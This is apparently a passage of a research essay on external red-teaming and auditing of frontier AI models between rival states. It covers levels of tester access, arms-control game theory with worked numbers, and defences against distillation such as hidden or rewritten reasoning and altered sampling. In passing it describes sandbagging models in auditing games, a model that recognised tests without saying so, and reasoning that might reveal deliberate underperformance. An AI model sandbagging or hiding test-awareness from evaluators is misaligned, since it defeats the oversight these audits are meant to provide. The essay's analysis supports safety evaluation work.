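Apart from the study of bias, all these experiments used behaviours that the researchers had planted, which weakens the comparison. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the success of tools for reading a model's internals depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, even when the behaviour was equally strong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether results from these games carry over to behaviours that arise on their own. The games would be a better guide if a host had planted the behaviour.

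### How much access do outside experts ask for?

Before most of these experiments, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from queries alone. With only queries, they added, auditors can't study the model separately from its filters, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers without correcting the underlying problems. They wanted auditors to have deeper access, including the model's internals, permission to fine-tune it, and documents about how the developer built it.

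*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended queries as the necessary minimum. Queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and avoid some risks of deeper access. The later experiments support Casper and colleagues most strongly on fine-tuning and training data, and least on reading the model's internals.

Casper and colleagues also described an arrangement that would suit a host worried about leaks. Testers could run any analysis they liked on the host's computers but couldn't copy the weights. In the paper's list of auditing techniques, copying is the only thing testers would lose compared with having the weights themselves. But they would have to trust the host's computers to run the real model.

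In 2026, researchers began to spell out how much access is enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- The basic level includes queries to a version without safeguards, the model's reasoning traces and a list of its safety measures.
- The middle level adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests.
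- The top level adds full access to the model's internals and complete internal reports. In January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried such deep access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have at least 20 working days, which the European Union's code of practice for AI developers considers appropriate for most tests. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer the middle level of access now without much security risk. But they have in mind evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements and fear being sued, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter a foreign intelligence service.

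*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from how much deception an audit could detect, then describes four levels of assurance and gives very rough costs.

| Level of assurance | Time | Rough cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and long-running concealment |
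| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered hardware |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

A red-teaming visit of a few weeks would provide limited assurance, because auditors at that level largely take the company's word for whatever they can't see, and a rival state won't accept that. For example, testers could correctly find that one model is safe while the host keeps a more dangerous one elsewhere, and even full access to the first model wouldn't reveal the second.

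Brundage and colleagues call the very high level "treaty-grade" and think the United States and China may need it to verify any agreement on AI safety. It would include unannounced inspections, records of how the company used its computers that nobody could secretly alter, and several audit teams working independently. In January 2026 they considered it infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

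### Which kinds of access are worth most?

The table ranks kinds of access by how much evidence each adds beyond ordinary queries. The order is a judgement, since no single experiment has compared them all.

| Access | What it adds to the evidence | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, records and staff | A great deal: it can expose planted behaviour that queries miss, and other models the host hasn't mentioned | The developer's research methods |
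| Fine-tuning on the host's computers | A great deal: it brought out hidden abilities that prompting missed | The model's full abilities, and perhaps ways to remove its safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | A great deal about dangerous abilities | Dangerous help during the test, such as working exploits |
| Reasoning traces | A fair amount: they help testers tell a refusal from a lack of ability | Some of the best material for training a student model |
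| More time | A fair amount: testers can design new tests and repeat failed ones | Little, if the host caps the number of answers |
| Output probabilities | A fair amount for rare failures | Little, if the host caps the number of queries |
| The host's own test methods and results | Some: they show testers what the host has missed | Some prompts and tools for getting the best out of a model |
| The model's internals | Little so far, though probes may help against sandbagging | Clues to the model's design, and possibly some of its weights |
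| A copy of the weights | Certainty about which model the testers are examining | The model itself |

Access to training data, records and staff is the most informative kind, and only access to the weights is more sensitive. A host could reduce the leak by letting testers search the data on its own premises, or by having an AI model search it for them, much as Lamerton and Roger did.

Fine-tuning yields more evidence relative to what it leaks, provided the host does the training. The blue team in the sandbagging game could use at most sixteen examples per test, and one was enough to expose Cedar. A host that trained its model on sixteen examples from the testers and kept the weights would reveal what the model can do, which is what the test is for, but very little about how it was built.

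Extra time may be the easiest improvement to make. The blue team missed the other sandbagging model partly because it ran out of time, and its 80 person-hours of training access equal one working week for two people.

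## When is the evidence worth what it gives away?

A host that trained its model on a few of the testers' examples would give them good evidence and keep most of its secrets, but it might still decide that the evidence wasn't worth the leak. For at least a century, governments have faced a similar choice whenever a rival has asked to inspect their weapons, and they have usually refused. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

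The explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) fits AI testing well. Inspectors have to see enough to tell whether the other side is keeping its promise, but what they learn may also help their own side in a war or an arms race. If the access that would reassure one state would endanger the other, the two can't make a deal, even when both would gain from one.

### A monitor and a state that might arm

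Coe and Vaynman treat the problem as a game between two states that are in dispute. One could secretly develop a new weapon, and the other wants to prevent this. Each round of the game goes as follows:

1. The monitoring state either offers the other a share of whatever they are disputing or resorts to conflict, meaning a war or an arms race, which ends the game.
2. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
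3. If it accepts, it decides whether to spend money on the weapon. The attempt may fail, and then the state has to pay again to try in the next round.
4. The monitoring state may find out about a failed attempt, and is more likely to do so if it has inspectors in the country.

Without a deal, the state tries to arm, and its rival either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. The state also keeps inspectors out, because they might learn something that would help its rival in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that the state isn't trying to hide the weapon, since everyone in this situation knows that it is arming.

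In a deal, the monitoring state makes more generous offers for as long as it doesn't catch the other cheating. If the deal concerns AI, the monitoring state is the tester and the state that might cheat is the host. The host will keep its promise only if honesty is worth at least as much as secret cheating:

δV ≥ −k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)(τP + (1 − τ)V)]

V is what the deal is worth to the host from the next round onwards, N is what the host would have with the new weapon, and P is what it would have if the tester caught it. An attempt to get the weapon costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the tester detects it with probability τ. δ is how much the two states value the next round compared with this one. More access raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough τ the transparency requirement.

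More access also gives the tester more secrets to exploit. Suppose the dispute is worth T in total, and the tester could get E by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. The host has to leave the tester at least E, so the most the host can get is:

V = T − E

If leaks raise E too far, the host will do better to end the tests and arm openly. The security requirement is that leaks stay small enough to prevent this. A deal is possible only if some level of access is both enough to deter cheating and safe.

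If inspections leaked nothing, E would stay the same no matter how much the tester saw. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and would never require perfect inspections. So fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control is rare.

### A worked example

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 points. An arms race would destroy 10 points and leave the tester with 50 and the host with 40. The host would have 80 if it secretly built a dangerous model. Each attempt to build one uses up 3.6 points and has a 20% chance of success. Both sides value a point in the next round at 90% of a point in this one.

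If testers learn nothing except whether the host is cheating, the tester will settle for 50 points and the deal can give the host the other 50. Honesty and undetectable cheating are then worth:

honesty: 0.9 × 50 = 45

cheating: −3.6 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50) = 46.8

The host would therefore cheat if it were sure to escape detection. If the tester caught every failed attempt, the host would end up in an arms race with 40 points instead of 50, and cheating would be worth only 39.6. Cheating and not cheating are worth the same to the host when the tester has a 25% chance of catching a failed attempt.

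Suppose testers also learn things that would win their side extra points in an arms race, at the host's expense. The tester will want those points in return for keeping to the deal, so the host's share shrinks. By the same arithmetic, every point of leakage raises the detection rate the tester needs by 2.5 percentage points. Once the leak is worth more than 6 points, the host's share falls below 44, and the host does better to end the tests and arm openly.

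The table compares a situation where the host's other secrets are mostly separate from what the testers examine with one where the two are mixed together.

| Access | Chance of catching a failed attempt | Secrets separate | Secrets mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, only spying | 10% | No leak; the host cheats | No leak; the host cheats |
| Supervised queries | 30% | Leak of 1 point; the tester needs 27.5%, so the deal holds | Leak of 4 points; the tester needs 35%, so the host cheats |
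| Fine-tuning on the host's computers | 50% | Leak of 3 points; the tester needs 32.5%, so the deal holds | Leak of 8 points; the host ends the tests |
| A copy of the weights | 90% | Leak of 20 points; the host ends the tests | Leak of 30 points; the host ends the tests |

The tester is equally good at catching cheats in both situations. When the secrets are mixed, each kind of access gives more away, and none of the four can support a deal. Nobody knows the real numbers for AI, so two governments could disagree about them and reach opposite conclusions about the same test.

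### Evidence from three periods

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him.

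Many American officials saw the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI test could produce the same misunderstanding. A host might refuse to show reasoning traces because it feared distillation, and the testers might conclude that it was hiding a dangerous model.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. The head of its navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", partly because France, a friendly country, would have seen that Britain was too weak to honour its promise to protect the French against Germany.

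In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze that would have required inspections. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count by then. Medium-range missiles on trucks were harder to count, since they could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a narrower method. A sensor at a factory could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles made there. American officials knew that some violations might escape this check.

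These arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, so the theory covers some of the most important cases. It is less certain that leaks caused the failures, because the evidence comes largely from what officials said, and fear of spies is a convenient excuse. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad. Still, the Soviets seem to have been worried about spying in particular, because in 1959 they accepted inspections in Antarctica, where inspectors would learn nothing about their other forces.

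### Which dangers would be safest to test for?

The INF sensor worked because the two sides could separate the banned missile from everything else in the factory. How well an AI test can make a similar separation depends on which danger it is testing for. If testers want to know whether a model can break into computer networks, they have to examine the ability the host most wants to hide, which is the same problem inspectors faced at Saddam's palaces.

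A test of whether a model helps make biological weapons should be easier to separate from military capabilities than a cyber test. Neither government wants a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, and a host gives up little military advantage by showing that its model won't. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that rivals would agree more easily on this test, though the testers would still have to protect their own knowledge of pathogens.

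The theory also assumes that the monitored state has promised something. If the two governments haven't agreed what a host must do about a dangerous model, a bad result breaks no promise and the tester has no agreed way to respond. The host would have given away information without gaining a more predictable rival. Before any test, the two sides would need to agree which results matter and what the host must do about them.

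In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) are pessimistic about AI agreements of any kind. They studied 24 military technologies, asking whether outsiders can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use it. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, inspectors need to look closely. If the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes many other secrets. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

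Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 are all in this zone. Only biotechnology has produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and states have never had a good way to check compliance with it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

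Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group, because the differences between military and civilian systems will be hidden in the code and both armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that states limit how they use AI instead of which systems they have, although a rival could then respond only after the damage is done.

Their forecast treats AI as one technology, but a test can be much narrower. Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, yet states accept inspections of them because nuclear technology has few other uses and inspectors learn little about the rest of the military. Testers who could ask a model only about pathogens would similarly learn little else. The model would still contain everything else, though, so the host would need some way to restrict testers to that subject.

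### Joint testing compared with other kinds of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could backfire:

- It could speed up the development of dangerous abilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival's AI catch up or get further ahead.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

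They then rated four kinds of cooperation against these risks. Verification methods check claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written rules and good practices, and infrastructure includes shared computers and software.

| Kind of cooperation | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
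| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Evaluations risk giving away more than verification does, mainly because testers are trying to discover something new. A verification method checks a claim the owner has already made, so the two sides can limit the check to facts that both know. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly over each other's territory only with approved cameras and sensors of a set resolution. Protocols are safer still because they mostly contain what everyone already knows.

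The ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid evaluations. But the "minimal to moderate" rating for harm may be too low for a red-teaming visit. The rating covers many kinds of activity, including writing test questions together, and Bucknall and colleagues say that giving a rival access to an actual model could create greater opportunities for harm.

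A rival that helped design a verification method could also hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to fake its own compliance, a risk that ordinary tests don't carry. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the two sides develop these tools in the open and pay outsiders to find faults.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to help police a ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that inspectors might have to visit the site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures from scientists. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground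 tests.

Daley thinks agreements on AI could get stuck in a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what it shows, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. In the rival's capital, opponents of the agreement point to that doubt and demand better proof. Better proof requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Better technology may not help, because an AI that can find violations in a set of records can also find other secrets in them. Daley warns that a monitored state must consider what its rival's future systems might extract from data it stores today. This is especially true of red-teaming, because testers would take home thousands of transcripts and the host couldn't know what a model built two years later might work out from them.

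Daley wrote about an agreement to declare large training runs, which is simpler than red-teaming in one respect because a run is either above the agreed size or not. Experts can always think of another way to attack a model, so an opponent of an agreement could ask for more tests indefinitely. The two sides could guard against this by fixing the number of queries, the subjects and the standard of proof before the test starts.

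The INF talks show that governments can escape the loop. Between the first and second rounds, negotiators asked for less access, both sides became less afraid of spying, and the American government accepted that a few violations might go undetected. Daley similarly recommends that designers measure what each kind of monitoring gives away, and that experts from both countries test the methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, but it took two decades.

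### Is it dangerous for rivals to know where they stand?

The leaks discussed so far hurt the host and help the tester, but some research suggests that knowing a rival's capabilities can hurt both. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that a disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other and, to their surprise, when the teams know more about each other's capabilities.

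A simple invented race between two teams shows how this can happen. Each team has an ability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its ability minus its safety, and the faster team wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of being safe. The teams are so hostile that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

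Suppose neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If both choose the same safety level, each has an even chance of winning. A team that adds a little safety is less likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end well. These effects balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose both abilities are public. The stronger team can set its safety level as high as its lead but no higher, because otherwise the weaker team could abandon safety and overtake it. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. The chance is only 20% when the lead is 0.8, but 90% when it is 0.1. Knowing both abilities makes the race more dangerous whenever the lead is less than 0.5, which happens three times in four.

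*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies races between states to use a dangerous new military technology. It finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close compete harder. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In the invented race above, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, so that example probably makes knowledge look more harmful than it would be in a real rivalry.

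Rivals can already estimate the gap between their public models, so a test would add to the danger of a race mainly if it revealed something about secret models. A test can also give both governments a reason to slow down, whoever is ahead, if it shows that the host's best model sometimes disobeys its operators.

### Reasons to accept some leakage

Sometimes a state gains by giving its rival useful information. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues take this case from Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about American weapons, which helped make sharing them possible.

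The example supports sharing safety methods more strongly than it supports red-teaming. The Americans chose what to explain, and Soviet experts did not get to examine an American bomb. An AI company could similarly explain how it trains a model to refuse requests about nerve gas without letting anyone test the model. Its rival would get a safer model of its own but no evidence about the company's model.

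West Germany's experience is a closer match. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe found that the officials also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, if they could confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. An AI developer ahead of its rivals might also rather lose some secrets than have a frightened government attack its data centres or steal its weights.

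Hosts may also overestimate what they would lose. Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that the inspections would hardly affect the balance of power. Companies and security agencies have similar reasons to call embarrassing facts secret. A government deciding whether to allow a test should ask someone other than the model's developer to estimate how much the test would reveal.

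Uncertainty about a rival's intentions can make monitoring seem worth the information it gives away. Vaynman argues that states rarely sign agreements with an enemy they are sure will cheat. If political change in the other country makes them less certain, they may risk cooperating, but only with intrusive monitoring to protect them. The INF Treaty came at such a time, when American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant what they said.

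### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons, and that AI has nothing comparable to count because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They expect China to sign an agreement, break it in secret and benefit while the United States obeys its own laws. They would rather deny China chips and the machines that make them.

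The objection to counting is a good one and applies to any treaty that tries to cap AI the way earlier treaties capped missiles. It is less damaging to red-teaming, which measures what a particular model can do, though testers would still have to repeat the work whenever the host changed the model.

The argument about cheating assumes that monitoring can't work. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, neither side has to be honest, but the tester must be likely enough to catch cheating. Dodge and Hochberg say that secret commercial models make verification impossible, but they don't examine particular methods or levels of access. Most relevantly, they warn that a state with little concern for compliance can use an agreement to study its rival's systems. If China sent testers to American companies and showed the Americans only an old model in return, the United States would be worse off.

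### Leaders, followers and near equals

A clear leader has the most to lose from a test and often the least to learn, especially if the follower publishes its weights. Daley notes that a leader expecting a lasting advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. The leader may also have less to fear for now. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races, finds that a follower won't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided it isn't very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile.

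The leader might do better to trade something other than access to its own models. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If coming first brings large rewards, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between leader and follower. The leader could, for example, offer help with medical AI and ask to test the follower's models without opening its own.

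A follower has more to gain from testing the leader's model. But if the follower's models are secret, letting the leader test them could expose how weak they are, just as inspectors would have exposed how little Britain had. A leader that discovered a wide gap might relax, or it might use the time to extend its lead by tightening controls on chips. A follower that can't predict how the leader would react has a reason to keep its models secret.

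Near equals have the best prospects for a fair exchange. Each would learn roughly as much as it gave away, and neither would lose much for long if the other was only months from building the same thing. They also have the strongest interest in warning each other, because neither can count on staying ahead. But Coe and Vaynman's appendix shows that even when both states can arm and both admit inspectors, a deal fails if the leaks are too dangerous for either one.

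Rivals that are nearly equal are also the most likely to race harder once they know how close they are. This matters less if their governments don't believe a small lead will decide the contest, and a test could then reassure both at modest risk. If they do believe it, the two sides should agree on safety rules before they compare models, because afterwards each might think it could win by ignoring the rules.

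## Can answers be withheld or altered to prevent copying and still count as evidence?

A host that accepts some leakage may still want to stop testers from training a student model on its model's answers. AI companies already try to stop their customers from doing this. They hide, summarise or rewrite the model's reasoning, change how the model picks its words, limit the number of queries, or add a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps them recognise a copy later. Some of these defences work by making the answers less informative, but honest testers need informative answers too.

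### Hiding the reasoning

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine versions of these defences. The teacher and the student were both open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts in maths, programming and general writing, and Jiang applied each defence to the same answers. Jiang then trained a separate copy of the student on each altered set of answers and tested it on programming tasks and on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems. The table's last column shows how the teacher's own answers scored on the maths problems after each defence.

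| Defence | Student's maths | Student's programming | Teacher's maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 68.4% | 94.5% | |
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Complete paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | About 72% |
| Plausible wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | About 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | About 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

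Removing the reasoning was the only change that made much difference. Training on answers alone cut the student's maths score by more than half, probably because the student learned to answer without working the problem out. It did no worse at programming, perhaps because a program already contains the steps of the solution.

The result probably exaggerates how well hidden reasoning protects a model. The student had gained nothing from copying even without a defence, so hiding the reasoning had no benefit to remove. The teacher's fall to 12.6% is also suspicious. Jiang removed the working after the teacher had finished, which can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the program that extracted the final answers probably often picked out the wrong text. If so, the student trained on many wrong answers, which would explain part of its collapse.

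Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues tested how much protection developers get from showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They point out that earlier studies measured student models straight after distillation, whereas a serious competitor would then use reinforcement learning to improve them. They had a weak model expand the summaries from commercial models into full working, then trained a small Llama model on the result. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well at maths as a student trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. The students had at most three billion parameters and were trained only on maths, so a larger model learning to write software might depend more on the full traces. Researchers have also recovered the hidden reasoning itself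 from commercial services.

Summaries are therefore a poor compromise for a test. The expanded working can be useful for training even if it differs from what the teacher wrote, but testers who want to know whether the model was deceiving them need the original. A model might write in its reasoning that it has recognised a test and will answer badly on purpose, then give an answer that looks like an honest mistake. A summary might leave out that reasoning, and testers couldn't trust a reconstruction to restore it.

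Even full reasoning traces don't reveal everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the underlying model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic could look for such cases in the model's internal calculations, but testers given only summaries would see neither the full traces nor those calculations.

### Rewriting the reasoning

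*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves a model's reasoning visible but makes it bad for training other models. The original model, called the teacher, answers a question as usual. A second model then rewrites the reasoning, under instructions to make it hard for a student model to learn from while keeping the text coherent and the final answer correct. The customer sees only the rewritten version.

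The researchers found a good instruction by trial and error. They had a model generate several, used each one to rewrite a set of answers, and trained small student models on the rewritten answers. They then gave the first model the results, showing how badly each group of student models had done, and had it generate new instructions.

With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. Their accuracy was up to 61.3% lower than that of students trained on the original answers. Paraphrasing the rewritten answers before training lowered accuracy even further. But Ma's team didn't follow the training with reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how much of the loss a determined copier could recover.

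The rewriting also raised the teacher's accuracy on MATH by about 22%, because the second model was much larger and corrected the teacher's mistakes. This helps customers but is a problem for testers, who would be measuring the two models together. The second model could also remove dangerous details or signs of deception from the teacher's answers.

### Changing how the model picks its words

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, alters the answer while the model is writing it. The developer doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. For each token v that could come next, the software estimates how much training on that token would harm the stand-in. It then adjusts the token's score:

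new score = log p(v) + λ × harm(v)

Here p(v) is the token's normal probability, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The softmax turns the new scores back into probabilities. Suppose "so" has a 60% chance of coming next and "therefore" has 30%. If λ × harm is 1 for "therefore" and 0 for every other token, "therefore" rises to 54% and "so" falls to 40%.

The teacher also gets worse, because the software sometimes pushes it away from the best word. At one setting, students lost about 40% of their accuracy and the teacher lost 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that such figures mean little unless researchers specify how many queries the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and which interface features it can use.

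Changing any of these assumptions can change the result. Deleting repeated passages from the answers recovered much of the students' lost accuracy. When the copier could make twice as many queries as it had prompts, the weaker settings of the defence had almost no effect. If the copier could also choose the first word of each answer, and had enough queries, even the stronger settings that Libon's team considered practical did little.

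A host has an advantage here because it can set the testers' quota and switch off features they don't need. But honest testers repeat their questions, and repetition weakens this defence. The host would degrade the evidence for everyone and do little to stop a patient copier.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes a gentler method. Computers make random choices from a starting number called a seed. The service groups questions by meaning, then chooses the seed according to the group and how many questions the customer has already asked in it. Each customer gets normal, random answers, but two customers who ask the same question for the first time get the same answer. A copier with hundreds of accounts therefore collects many duplicates. Training on ordinary answers raised a Llama model's score on the GSM8K math test from 43.6% to 73.4%, while training on answers sampled this way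 raised it to only 62.7%.

This method neither damages the evidence nor prevents copying when a team has only one account. But if twenty testers with separate accounts each sent the same dangerous request once, they might receive the same refusal twenty times and count it as twenty independent results. A host that uses the method on its public service should switch it off for testers.

### How suspicion weakens a clean result

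In a September advisory, three US security agencies told companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. A Chinese red team would be an obvious suspect, and it would know that the US government had recommended this.

Kaur's hypothetical red-teaming campaign would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so it is 9 times as likely to fail against a safe model as against a dangerous one. If there is a 10% chance that the host has altered the answers enough to make any campaign fail, the campaign would fail 91% of the time against a safe model and 19% of the time against a dangerous one, which lowers the ratio to 4.8. If the chance of alteration is 50%, the ratio falls to 1.7. Failure could be even weaker evidence of safety in practice, because a host with a dangerous model has more reason to interfere.

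Alarming results are more reliable than reassuring ones when the host may have secretly altered the model's answers. If a model writes a working exploit even though the host may have weakened it, the testers can be confident that the real model is at least that capable. A secretly altered test can therefore still alarm the rival, but it is much less effective at providing the reassurance the host usually wanted.

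### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic briefly used hidden alteration on a public model. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for certain kinds of request. It sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and apparent attempts at distillation, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the customer.

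Anthropic treated requests about building leading language models differently. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which gave designing AI chips and building training systems as examples. Fable would still handle these requests, but less effectively, and the customer would not be told. Anthropic planned to do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal state or slightly adjusting its weights. It expected this to affect only a small percentage of users.

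Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects article, accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose the visible limits, but said he could no longer trust the best model in the world for work in his own field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the plan "shockingly hostile". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared the plan would obstruct academic research.

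Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told WIRED, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Requests about building leading models now go to an Opus model, as other restricted requests do, and customers can see when this happens. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI models closely, would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

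The original plan would have spoiled an important safety test. Governments want to know whether a model could greatly speed up AI research, and testers would check this by giving it the kind of work that set off the hidden limits. They would have concluded that Fable was worse at AI research than it was. Anthropic says early prototypes of the limits caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. A tester who saw those failures would have blamed the model.

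Visible limits damage the evidence much less. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable's attempts had fallen back to Opus. Fable scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights but not those limits, scored 88.0%. Testers who know which answers came from Opus can exclude them, but they still need a version without safeguards to find out what Fable would have done in those cases.

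It isn't clear how much the limits reduced copying. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable to speed up their own work. The US agencies' later allegation about Moonshot's use of Fable suggests otherwise. But Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Fable's cyber safeguards had stopped a rival developer from using it to improve its own model's hacking skills.

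### Defences that leave the answers alone

Limiting queries reduces how much testers can copy and leaves the model's answers unchanged. The 3,000 failure-free attempts needed to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand would give testers about 3 million tokens, at 1,000 tokens per attempt. That is less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would require about 3 billion tokens, close to DeepSeek's total. The host and the tester can weigh this trade-off and agree on a query limit in advance.

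A watermark can help a host prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. Ma's team put a secret association between two phrases into 10% of a teacher model's answers. A student model trained on those answers tends to learn the association, so the developer can send the first phrase to a suspected copy and check whether it replies with the second. With 20 queries, the researchers detected copies in at least 99% of trials and had false alarms in at most 2%.

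The newer watermark didn't lower the teacher's accuracy, whereas two older ones that change token probabilities cut it from 89% to about 70%. A host could therefore watermark a test without spoiling it if it chose the right method and told the testers to expect some marked answers. The main weakness is that the host must be able to query the copy. It could do that if a Chinese company published the copy's weights, but probably not if a government kept the model for its own use.

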